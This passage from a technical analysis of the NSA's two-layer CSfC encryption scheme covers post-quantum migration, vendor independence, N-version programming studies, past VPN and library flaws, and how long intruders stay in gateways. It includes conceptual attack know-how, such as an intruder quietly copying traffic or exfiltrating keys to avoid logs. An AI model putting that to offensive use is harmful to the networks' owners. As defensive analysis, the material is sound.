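3. One gateway sends its ML-KEM public key, now split across several encrypted messages.
4. The other gateway uses it to lock up a random 256-bit secret, and returns the result, which is also 1,568 bytes long.
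5. Both gateways combine the new secret with the keys from step 2 and derive a fresh set.
6. They prove their identities with signatures that also cover the earlier messages, so neither side can have missed a change along the way.

The final keys depend on both exchanges. An adversary who breaks P-384 can read the ML-KEM messages but cannot recover the secret inside them. If ML-KEM turns out to be flawed, P-384 still protects the tunnel against ordinary computers. Designers were forced into this arrangement by packet size, but it also means users don't have to rely on a single, fairly new algorithm.

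The inner TLS connections on some mobile devices do not need the extra step because they run over a transport protocol that already splits long messages.

The table shows how many encryption layers would still protect recorded IPsec traffic after different kinds of break, assuming that AES remains secure and both products work correctly.

| Key agreement in the two layers | Elliptic curves broken | 3072-bit Diffie-Hellman broken | Large quantum computer | ML-KEM broken |
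|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 in both | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| P-384 in one, Diffie-Hellman in the other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| P-384 in both, pre-shared key added to one | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P-384, then ML-KEM-1024, in both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second row requires no extra mathematics and would help if a discovery affected only one family of algorithms. The fourth fails only if an adversary can break both elliptic curves and ML-KEM, which would defeat both layers.

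Signatures will take longer to replace. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for a P-384 signature, which makes certificates larger. Ivezic (2026) reported in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, found vendors already shipping post-quantum key exchange but making slower progress on signatures.

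### The December 2026 disclosures

Until late 2026, the usual reason to hurry the move to post-quantum cryptography was the threat of a quantum computer that nobody had yet built. The NSA (2026) gave another reason on 2 December, when it advised owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems to accelerate the move immediately because AI companies had reported discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

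Three days later, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Researchers at each company, working independently on unreleased models, had found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet traffic relies on. The flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They had planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

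The flaw very probably lies in older public-key cryptography. The best public clue is the recommended fix, a move to the post-quantum standards. That move replaces the methods for key agreement and signatures but leaves AES unchanged, so it would be a strange response to a weakness in AES. Every public-key method that version 1.3.0 requires is of this older kind.

This does not show that anyone can read traffic on a CSfC link. Neither the companies nor the NSA has said publicly whether the weakness affects RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic curves, whether it extends to the key sizes that CSfC uses, or how much computation an attack would take. An attack that made a 3072-bit problem a thousand times easier would be a major discovery, but the problem would still be far too hard to solve in practice. An attack that made P-384 practical to break would defeat both layers of any link that relied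 on P-384 alone.

The official reassurances leave open whether classified data is safe. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quoted the NSA and two other federal bodies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. Both assurances are about the public at large. Both could be true even if an attack existed that was too expensive to use on ordinary people, and a foreign intelligence service might be willing to pay for such an attack to break a Top Secret link.

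The NSA's press release does not mention CSfC, though its advice covers CSfC solutions on National Security Systems. The agency's list of packages still appears to show the March 2026 version as the approved one for links between sites, and no later edition that turns the CNSA 2.0 objectives into requirements. The NSA may have told registered customers more privately.

A purchasing rule may require the change sooner than the package does. Otto reported that new acquisitions for National Security Systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An agency that buys gateways that month could meet the package's minimum and still break the purchasing rule. An executive order issued earlier in 2026 also moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

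The NSA's advisory lists six steps, starting with an inventory of the cryptography in use, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). The inventory should be easier for CSfC owners than for most others, because an agency with a registered solution already has a record of its products, and the package has limited its choice of algorithms. The agency's next step would be to find the links that use the same algorithm family in both layers without a pre-shared key, since a single discovery about that family could do the most damage there.

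Equipment may be harder to fix than settings. A gateway checks the signature on each software update before installing it, and some devices have the checking method built permanently into their hardware. An adversary who can forge those signatures could use a false update to take over the gateway, even if its key exchange is secure. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The March 2026 edition of the campus Wi-Fi package added requirements for software signing, but only as objectives.

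The NSA states that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later, and no upgrade can protect what they have already recorded. If an adversary recorded a message sent last year through two P-384 tunnels, its secrecy depends on P-384 remaining unbroken for as long as the message needs to stay secret.

In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind the replacement algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Otto, the company said that the method gives no practical way to break either standard, but that it was now somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Anthropic says this work is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

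The lattice results do not justify staying with CNSA 1.0, because a quantum computer would break its methods. But CNSA 2.0 offers only ML-KEM for general key agreement, so once both layers have moved to CNSA 2.0, they will again share an algorithm. In 2025 NIST chose a backup called HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, but CNSA 2.0 does not include it. For now, an agency that wants one layer to stay secure even if both elliptic-curve and lattice cryptography are broken has to give that layer a pre-shared key.

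## What makes two commercial products independent

A pre-shared key protects a link if the mathematics fails, but it doesn't protect the link from programmers' mistakes, which were the NSA's main reason for wanting a second product. If the outer gateway has a security flaw, the link's secrecy depends on whether the inner gateway has one too.

Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of the other. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. Different brand names are weak evidence that two products fail independently. The December 2020 edition of the NSA's *Components List* included gateways from PacStar, a maker of rugged communications equipment, that ran Cisco's virtual firewall, ASAv. An agency that put one of these in front of a Cisco firewall would have had two brands running much the same code.

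### The diversity rules, then and now

Another NSA rule would have excluded that pairing, because it forbids the two gateways from sharing an operating system. The rule goes back to the NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012), under which two releases of the same operating system did not count as different.

The 2012 package was less strict about cryptographic libraries, the ready-made code that carries out encryption and checks certificates. Many manufacturers build on the same free library, OpenSSL, so two gateways that otherwise have little in common can contain the same bug. The NSA wrote that different libraries would be beneficial, but it accepted that customers might be unable to find out which library a gateway used, so it asked them to choose different ones only if they knew. The current rules for links between sites require different libraries.

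| Feature of the two gateways | August 2012 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Different, and neither a subsidiary of the other | Different, or one manufacturer whose two products the NSA has found to be independent |
| Hardware | Physically separate | Physically separate |
| Operating system | Different | Different |
| Cryptographic library | Different if the customer can find out | Different |

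The NSA has therefore become stricter about shared code and less strict about whether both products come from the same company. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a single bug from affecting both layers, because the company name is only a rough guide to the code in a product.

The 2012 package also separated the equipment supporting the inner and outer gateways. Each layer needed its own certificate authority. The inner gateways' authority was on the Red network, which carries unencrypted classified data. The outer gateways' authority was on a management network in the Gray zone, the part between the inner and outer gateways, where classified data has one layer of encryption. Each layer also had its own administration computers, so that malware on one of them would be less likely to affect both tunnels. The NSA recommended but did not require different vendors for the two certificate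 authorities.

The administrators were harder to separate than the products. In one of the two architectures in the package, a single group at a central site managed the gateways at every site. If that group misread an instruction, it could put the same wrong setting into both layers, even if the layers used different brands.

### What a single manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer that wants to supply both layers must document how its two products resemble each other and how they differ. According to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, the comparison has to cover:

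- the hardware that performs the cryptography
- the software code base, including the operating system
- the cryptographic libraries
- the development teams

When one manufacturer makes both products, the NSA calls it "a fundamental requirement" that their code bases be significantly different. The manufacturer must also describe how it keeps the risk of tampering in its supply chain no higher than it would be with two vendors. The NSA reviews the documents and decides whether they are sufficient.

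Few companies have publicly listed approvals. In December 2020 the NSA linked to approvals for Cisco, covering mobile access and connections between sites, and for Samsung, covering stored data. A later edition of the list, with entries up to March 2025, includes only Samsung and Curtiss-Wright, a defense manufacturer, both for stored data. Samsung's approval covers the encryption built into its Android 13 phones, paired with its own file-encryption program. Curtiss-Wright's covers the hardware and software encryption layers of one storage unit. Cisco's approvals may still stand, because the later list refers readers to the program office for approval letters.

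Two manufacturers do not have to show any of this. The NSA says manufacturer diversity "will continue to be accepted to constitute independent layers". An agency must still choose different operating systems and libraries, but nobody has to compare the two development teams or trace the chips in both boxes to their sources. The presumption is convenient because rival companies are unlikely to show each other their code. It also means the NSA publicly asks for more evidence of independence from one company than from two.

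The presumption matters more as the choice of vendors narrows. The December 2020 list had IPsec gateways from 11 vendors, while the later list has them from five: Aruba, Cisco, Juniper, Palo Alto Networks and Persistent Systems. An agency that uses MACsec for one layer can also choose CommScope's Ruckus switches.

Mergers further narrow the choice of independent vendors. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which already owned Aruba, completed its purchase of Juniper in July 2025. The 2012 rule barred pairing two vendors if one was a subsidiary of the other, but read literally, it does not cover two companies with the same parent. For now, the purchase probably has little effect on whether existing products share bugs, because the two companies wrote their operating systems separately over many years. The effect would be greater if the new owner merged their engineering teams, moved both product lines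 to common components or had both use the same suppliers.

### How correlation weakens the second layer

A simple formula gives the cost of imperfect independence. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker has a usable flaw in a gateway at a given moment, and suppose it is the same for both gateways. Let ρ be the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the gateways always fail together. Then:

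P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both gateways fail if their failures are independent, and the second is the extra risk from whatever the products have in common. If *p* is 10% and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If ρ is 0.3, the formula adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the total is 3.7%.

These numbers are illustrative. The NSA has not published an estimate of either quantity for CSfC products. But the formula also shows what happens as products improve:

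| Chance that one gateway fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

Cutting each gateway's probability of failure from 10% to 1% makes a joint failure a hundred times rarer if the failures are independent, but only about 12 times rarer if their correlation is 0.3. When the probability of failure *p* is very small, the probability of a joint failure is close to ρ*p*, where ρ is the correlation. Adding the second gateway then reduces the risk by a factor of about 1/ρ, or a little over three when ρ is 0.3, however good the gateways are. An agency that buys two excellent products therefore has more to lose from hidden similarities than one that buys two mediocre products.

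When an administrator learns that one gateway is broken, the same correlation affects the chance that the other is broken too. That chance stays at 10% if the failures are independent but rises to 37% if ρ is 0.3. Unrelated flaws can also overlap in time by chance, but how often they do depends largely on how quickly agencies install fixes.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

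Software engineers debated independence long before CSfC existed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal of N-version programming to 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Airbus used two versions to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much.

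The method promised great reliability if the versions failed independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published a test of that assumption:

1. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other.
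2. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers, for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere.
3. The experimenters ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on a few. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 180 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

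The experiment still showed some benefit from diversity. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published four years later, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three that votes. Voting therefore cut failures about 17-fold, but would have cut them nearly 500-fold if the versions had failed independently. If the versions are treated as equally reliable, those figures imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between any two of them, so even a slight correlation can remove most of the theoretical benefit when each program rarely fails.

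Often, the same inputs triggered different mistakes in the students' programs. Many of these faults looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined them in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. The students had given a clue in their questionnaires by naming surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

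Eckhardt and Lee had already turned this idea into mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Its average over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a typical program. Two teams that work without any contact both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

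P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 27% of inputs are hard, that each team has a 37% chance of getting any one of them wrong, and that both teams handle all the other inputs correctly. A single program then fails on about 10% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.27 × 0.37², or 3.7%. This is the correlated case from the table above. The two teams never communicated, so the correlation comes entirely from the problem they both had to solve.

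Littlewood and Miller offered a way out in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They supposed that the two teams deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the hard inputs never overlap, the programs never fail together.

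This suggests that the NSA is right to look at more than the products' brands. Two companies that hire similar engineers, read the same standard and program in the same language are close to Eckhardt and Lee's model. Using different code bases, libraries and hardware brings them closer to Littlewood and Miller's model, especially if those differences lead the engineers to find different things difficult.

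Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, the main defender of N-version programming, argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual process with classroom programmers. He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. A later experiment by his group produced six versions, each in a different programming language. Of the 82 faults the group removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including one identical pair.

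Knight and Leveson answered that these were counts of faults, whereas voting depends on whether programs fail together. Different faults can also cause programs to fail together. They found no test of independence in the published results. They also thought the stricter process might do harm, since specifying the design in more detail leaves the teams less room to differ.

That last objection applies to CSfC. The NSA wants every gateway to implement the same protocols and pass tests drawn from the same Protection Profile, its published requirements for that class of product. This should raise the quality of each gateway, but it also gives manufacturers the same difficult tasks and leaves the same gaps in their testing. Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggested that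 the people who write the tests may overlook the same things as the programmers.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports another experiment, led by NASA, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, it confirmed their result that failures were not independent. But these programs were less reliable than those in the first experiment. Their average failure rate was 0.006, while groups of three failed at a rate of 0.0002, a 30-fold improvement. Joint failures were only about twice as common as independence would predict. The difference from the first experiment fits the formula, in which correlation raises the joint failure rate by a smaller factor when the individual products are less reliable.

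*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compared a newer project with NASA's and still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic". Both sides had evidence that several versions can be more reliable than one, but the experiments that tested for independence did not find it.

The experiments are only an analogy for CSfC, because its two gateways neither vote nor handle the same input. The outer gateway receives raw traffic from the internet, and the inner one receives only what the outer one lets through. This favors CSfC, since an attacker often cannot reach the inner gateway without first taking over the outer one. However, the experiments used random inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that does damage and can use a different one against each gateway.

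The Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program because language models have made each extra version cheap. In principle, a manufacturer could use these models to build a second gateway from scratch for much less money. But if the same model writes both gateways, or if two rival manufacturers use the same model, the products may share coding patterns and mistakes. The NSA's published criteria for a single manufacturer cover development teams but do not mention coding tools.

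### Flaws that spread through shared code

Many serious flaws affect only one manufacturer's products. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its older firewalls. The code could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic, but a second layer from another vendor would have kept the data secret. The NSA had worried about this kind of planted weakness in 2012. Flaws that affect several vendors' products are less common, but they test the diversity rules better.

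The best known is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. It was in the code that handles the heartbeat, a short message that one end of a TLS connection sends to check that the other end is still there. The sender states the message's length, and the receiver sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the rest from the server's memory, which could hold passwords or private keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of the secure servers among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable. Cisco and Juniper both had to patch products.

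The bug would not have affected either layer of a CSfC link between two sites, because IPsec does not use the TLS heartbeat. On a mobile design with TLS inside IPsec, the inner server might have leaked memory, but an outsider would have had to get through the outer tunnel to exploit the bug. The diversity rules would have contributed little to this protection. If the bug had been in OpenSSL's certificate-checking code, which an IPsec gateway may also use, the 2012 rules would have allowed it in both gateways.

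A bug of that kind appeared in March 2022. A malformed certificate could send OpenSSL into an endless calculation before it had checked who signed the certificate. The same bug was in LibreSSL, a library that developers had split off from OpenSSL in 2014. An agency with OpenSSL in one gateway and LibreSSL in the other would have satisfied a simple reading of the library rule and still had the bug in both. The link would have gone down without exposing any secrets, which is tolerable under the NSA's argument for two layers. A bug in the same inherited code that leaked the contents of memory would have been far more serious, so the two libraries ought to differ in origin as well as in name.

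In January 2026, the OpenSSL project disclosed another serious flaw, in which a specially made encrypted message could overwrite part of a program's memory and perhaps let an attacker run code. The flaw was in how OpenSSL handled CMS, a format used for secure email among other things. Setting up an IPsec tunnel does not normally involve CMS messages, so most gateways would have been exposed only through some other function. If one of the two gateways was exposed, the requirement that they use different libraries should have protected the other, provided that its library did not contain the same code.

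### Flaws that spread through shared standards

Different code does not help if the specification leads programmers into the same mistake. *The Dangers of Key Reuse* (Felsch et al., 2018) describes an example in IKE, the protocol that IPsec gateways use to identify each other and agree on keys. An old version of IKE lets each gateway prove its identity by decrypting a random number with its private RSA key. Some gateways responded differently depending on whether the decrypted message had the right format. An attacker could send many altered messages, watch the responses, and gradually make the gateway perform a private-key operation of the attacker's choice.

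The gateways also used the same RSA key in newer versions of the protocol, so an attacker could exploit the old mode to forge a signature for a newer version and pose as the gateway. The researchers found the weakness in products from Cisco, Huawei, Clavister and ZyXEL, which had each written code with the same kind of flaw.

CSfC would probably have kept both layers of encryption. The NSA's 2012 package required elliptic-curve signatures in both, so gateways that followed it had no reason to hold an RSA key for these connections. The current rules allow RSA, so it is important to switch off the old mode. Of the four companies, only Cisco has gateways on the later Components List, so a pair from two listed vendors would have included at most one product the study found to be flawed.

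Felsch and colleagues also showed that when gateways use weak passwords to identify each other, an attacker could guess those passwords offline. This weakness is in the standard, so it affects every product that follows the standard. CSfC gateways avoid it by using certificates instead of passwords.

The diversity rules might not have prevented a failure in how some products generated random numbers. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, and for many years manufacturers could get government approval for a random-number generator called ANSI X9.31. The generator needs its own secret key, but the standard did not specify how to create it. Cohney, Green and Heninger read the certification documents of hundreds of products and found 12 in which the manufacturer had written a fixed key into the code (*Practical State Recovery Attacks against Legacy RNG Implementations*, 2018).

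Anyone who extracted that key from one copy of the product could predict the numbers every other copy produced. The researchers demonstrated this on older Fortinet VPN gateways and decrypted connections just by listening to them.

Suppose both gateways on a link had this defect, each with a different fixed key. An attacker could recover the outer gateway's secrets from recorded traffic, decrypt the outer layer, and then do the same to the inner one. This would have worked even if the gateways came from different manufacturers and used different operating systems and libraries. Both products might have passed their tests, since the certification documents described the fixed keys openly. Choosing two defective products would have been rare, because only a small share of the products had the defect. CSfC would have prevented this pairing only if the NSA or an evaluator had rejected the generator.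 NIST withdrew its approval of the generator at the start of 2016.

### Flaws in a shared platform or a single maker's range

Some gateways on the NSA's list are programs that run in a virtual machine on an ordinary server. In 2020 the NSA listed virtual gateways from Cisco, Aruba and Palo Alto Networks, all of which could run on VMware's ESXi hypervisor. Two gateways from different companies, each with its own operating system, may therefore run on the same hypervisor from a third company.

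In March 2025 Broadcom disclosed three flaws in its VMware software that attackers were already using. Together they could let someone with administrator rights inside one virtual machine take control of the server running it. On a CSfC link, the attacker would first have needed another flaw to take over the outer gateway. The VMware flaws would then have given the attacker the outer server, but the inner layer would have stayed secure because the NSA requires the inner gateway to run on separate hardware. If the NSA had allowed both virtual gateways on one server, the attacker could have moved directly from one to the other.

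In September 2025, Cisco disclosed a flaw in how both its firewalls and its routers handled web requests. The two product families run different operating systems, which makes them an obvious pair for a company that wants to supply both layers. The flaw therefore bears on approvals for a single manufacturer to do so. An attacker could run code on the firewalls without logging in, and on the routers with a low-privilege account.

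A correctly configured CSfC link should still have kept both layers, because the package tells administrators to block all traffic except what the tunnels need, which would have made the vulnerable web services unreachable from the public network. Both product families had the flaw even though they ran different operating systems. If one layer had used a Cisco gateway and the other a different company's, a mistake in the filtering rules would have exposed only the Cisco gateway to this flaw.

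## What happens while one layer is broken

A CSfC link with one broken gateway still protects its data, but only with a single commercial product, which the NSA does not allow for classified information. Under the 2012 argument for two layers, this state is temporary because someone is supposed to notice the failure and repair the outer gateway before the inner one also fails. If a gateway stops working altogether, users are supposed to lose only their connection.

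Whether that is realistic depends on how long intruders go unnoticed in commercial gateways, how long repairs take, and how often new flaws turn up in the product that still works.

### How the design should reveal a breach

The most reliable alarm comes from the inner gateway, which blocks and logs any unexpected traffic. If an intruder in the outer gateway explores the Gray network or tries to log in to the inner gateway, that should trigger the alarm.

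Changes to settings should raise another alarm. Under the NSA's 2012 rules, the administrator and the auditor keep a baseline copy of each gateway's configuration, and an automated process logs every change in detail. If an intruder opens a port or adds an account, the log should contain a change that no administrator can explain. The auditor and the administrator must be different people, so that nobody approves their own changes.

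The outer gateway also keeps its own log, which staff read on the Gray management network. The log records logins, attempts to gain extra privileges, certificate operations, clock changes and self-test results.

The last two alarms are less reliable because they depend largely on the outer gateway to report on itself. An intruder who controls the gateway's software may be able to stop the log entries or make it report its old settings. Only the inner gateway's alarm comes from a machine the intruder does not yet control.

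An alarm is also useful only once someone sees it. The 2012 rules required the administrator and auditor to review the logs at least weekly, so the "early warning" could go unseen for almost seven days. The NSA's current monitoring annex clarifies the review period and adds "Zero Trust" concepts, which means that a network should not trust a device merely because of its location.

### An intruder who only copies traffic

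A patient intruder in the outer gateway can avoid setting off the inner gateway's alarm by copying packets instead of attacking the inner gateway. The outer gateway removes the outer layer of encryption from arriving packets as part of its normal work, so the copies have only one layer left. The inner gateway still receives its normal traffic and has nothing unusual to log.

The copies have to leave through the Black network, the untrusted network outside the outer gateway, where they add to the outgoing traffic. The outer gateway's filters should block them, but the intruder controls those filters. A separate router or sensor between the gateway and the carrier could detect packets going to an unknown address. The 2012 package made both such a router and intrusion detection on the Gray network optional.

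Even a sensor might miss a careful adversary. An adversary that already records the carrier's line needs only the outer keys, not copies of the packets, to remove the outer layer of encryption from the recording. Under the 2012 rules, the gateways renew those keys every eight hours, and each new set is less than a hundred bytes. A monitor that looks for unusual volumes of traffic would not detect so little data.

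An intruder who gets through the outer layer still cannot read the classified data, but can see the inner gateways' addresses and how much they send and when. This can be revealing if two headquarters suddenly start sending more traffic. The intruder can also record the encrypted traffic and may be able to decrypt it later if someone breaks the public-key methods or finds that the inner product generated its keys badly.

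### How long intruders stayed in commercial gateways

Three campaigns against firewalls that also serve as VPN gateways suggest how long an outer layer can stay broken. Two targeted Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) family.

| Campaign | Earliest known activity | Discovery | First fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco ASA, 2023–24 | Early November 2023 | Early January 2024 | 24 April 2024 |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2024 | 26 March 2024 | 10 April 2024 | 14 April 2024 |
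| Cisco ASA, 2025 | Not established publicly | By May 2025 | 25 September 2025 |

Talos, Cisco's security research group, described the first campaign in *ArcaneDoor* (2024). Spies had broken into government networks in several countries, and a customer alerted Cisco after noticing something suspicious. The intruders had switched off logging on the devices, and Talos could not determine how they first got in. Cisco released fixes nearly six months after the first sign of the attackers' infrastructure, and most of that time passed after the discovery.

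The Palo Alto case went much better. The security firm Volexity found the intrusion while monitoring a client's network, when it saw suspicious traffic coming from the firewall itself. The manufacturer released its first fixes four days later. The 2012 CSfC package left this kind of independent monitoring optional on the Black side.

In 2025 several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on older ASA models. According to Cisco, the attackers disabled logging, intercepted the commands administrators typed, and crashed devices to prevent analysis. On some models they also altered the startup software so that their access survived restarts and upgrades, which means that installing a fix on a device altered this way would not have restored the layer.

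On the day Cisco released its fixes, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued Emergency Directive 25-03. It gave agencies until the end of the next day to check their public-facing ASA devices for intruders and update those Cisco still supported. In November CISA reported that some agencies had marked devices as patched that were still running vulnerable versions.

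The December 2020 CSfC Components List included Palo Alto gateways and ASAv, the virtual version of Cisco's ASA, and both companies are among the five with gateways on the later list. The Palo Alto attackers and the 2025 Cisco attackers got in through web services for remote users, which a correctly filtered link between sites hides from the public network, so the campaigns do not show that CSfC links were breached. They are better evidence of how long a capable intruder can stay hidden than of how often CSfC gateways fail.

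Filtering cannot hide all of a VPN gateway's software from attackers, because the gateway has to answer key-exchange messages. In September 2025 the firewall maker WatchGuard disclosed a flaw in its key-exchange software that let an outsider run code on the device without logging in. It disclosed another in December, which attackers were already using. WatchGuard is not among the five vendors on the later list, but every gateway on that list also has to run key-exchange software.

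### Who decides how quickly to patch

CISA's emergency directives do not apply to National Security Systems. For CSfC, the NSA leaves patching to local policy. Its public guidance requires staff to test critical patches and then apply them to all components, but sets no deadline. The 2012 package also set no deadline for installing patches, though it did for reviewing logs, replacing certificates and adopting new editions of the package.

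A fix has to pass through several hands before it restores a layer:

1. The manufacturer finds the cause, writes a fix and releases it.
2. The agency's administrator obtains the file and verifies its signature or hash. The Gray management network may not connect directly to the Red or Black network, so the administrator needs a controlled way to bring the file in.
3. Staff test the fix to make sure that the two gateways still work together.
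4. They install it at each site, usually with a restart that interrupts the link.

The agency controls every step except the first. Local control makes some sense, because an office can close its link overnight more easily than a ship on operations can. But it also means two agencies with identical gateways may be exposed to the same flaw for very different lengths of time.

The NSA issues risk notifications with advice on countermeasures, and it can move a product to its list of archived components. An agency that uses an archived product must replace it when the agency renews its registration or changes the solution, or sooner if security risks require it.

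Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a rough idea of how quickly ordinary organizations fix flaws in VPNs and other devices at the network's edge. During the year, they fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws the report covered, and the median fix took 32 days. CSfC owners have trained administrators and relatively few devices, which should make them faster, but their isolated networks and testing requirements may slow them down. The NSA does not publish such figures for its registered solutions.

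### The chance that the inner layer fails too

Suppose the outer layer stays broken for a time *T*, in years, and usable flaws in the inner product appear at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that at least one appears while the outer layer is broken is:

P(overlap) = 1 − e^(−λT)

If *T* is 30 days and flaws appear twice a year, λT is 2 × 30/365, or 0.164, and the chance of an overlap is about 15%. If flaws appear eight times a year, the chance is about 48%.

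| Outer layer broken for | Two usable inner flaws a year | Eight a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4% | 14% |
| 30 days | 15% | 48% |
| 120 days | 48% | 93% |

These rates are illustrative, not measured. A flaw is "usable" only if the attacker knows about it and can reach it from the outer gateway. Most flaws in a firewall's web pages would not count, because the inner gateway should not offer those pages on the Gray network. Two a year may be too high for a well-configured gateway. The durations are easier to defend, since 120 days is about the time between Cisco joining the 2025 investigation and releasing its fixes.

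In another respect the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that the inner gateway has no usable flaw on the day the outer one breaks. If each inner flaw stays open for a time *D* before the agency patches it, a flaw that appeared shortly before the breach also counts:

P(overlap) = 1 − e^(−λ(T + D))

When *T* and *D* are both 30 days, the chance rises from 15% to 28% at two flaws a year, and from 48% to 73% at eight. Patching the inner gateway a day sooner reduces the risk as much as discovering an intruder in the outer one a day sooner. An agency that can't tell whether its outer gateway is sound can still reduce the risk by patching the inner gateway quickly.

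Even when both layers are broken at the same time, the attacker cannot always decrypt everything they have recorded. IPsec gateways agree on fresh keys for each session and should delete the old ones, so an attacker who takes over the inner gateway in June normally cannot decrypt a recording from March. But a flaw in how the inner gateway generated its keys would expose the March recording, even if the agency had repaired the outer gateway long before anyone discovered the flaw.

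### Faster discovery and faster repair

AI systems are likely to help attackers find flaws faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated company networks.

Such tests do not measure the yearly rate of flaws in VPN gateways, and a test without active defenders is weak evidence of whether an AI intruder would escape notice on a link whose logs someone reads. But if models can break into networks cheaply, it is harder to assume that only a few intelligence services can afford to look for a flaw in the inner gateway while they wait inside the outer one.

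Defenders can use the same ability. The security company AISLE used its AI system to find all 12 flaws that the OpenSSL project fixed in January 2026, including the serious one in its handling of secure email messages. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years. The project adopted AISLE's proposed fixes for five of the 12.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested how well AI systems find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and correctly repaired 68%. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. A manufacturer that can produce a correct fix in an hour could shorten the first step of patching from months to days.

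The agency's own steps are harder to shorten. If AI raises the rate of usable inner flaws from two a year to eight, *T* and *D* together must fall from 60 days to 15 to keep the chance of an overlap at 28%. Faster fixes from the manufacturer help only if the agency also tests and installs them faster, and they don't reveal an intruder who is quietly copying traffic. Publishing a fix can also raise the risk for a while, since attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

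Over a longer period, AI-assisted review may instead make new discoveries of serious flaws less frequent. If a product contains a limited number of these flaws, review could remove most of them. The old flaws in OpenSSL suggest such a backlog exists. But manufacturers keep adding code, and attackers may find flaws that the manufacturer's tools have missed. For the next few years, an agency would be safer planning for more frequent patches.

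### When the link goes dead

Patching usually interrupts service, so an agency's tolerance for downtime affects how quickly it repairs a broken layer. In 2012 the NSA considered loss of availability a low risk, because a failed link discloses nothing and users should notice it immediately.

Two layers make interruptions more common than one because traffic between two sites passes through four gateways instead of two. If each gateway works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, two gateways cause about 18 hours of downtime a year and four cause about 35, which many offices could tolerate.

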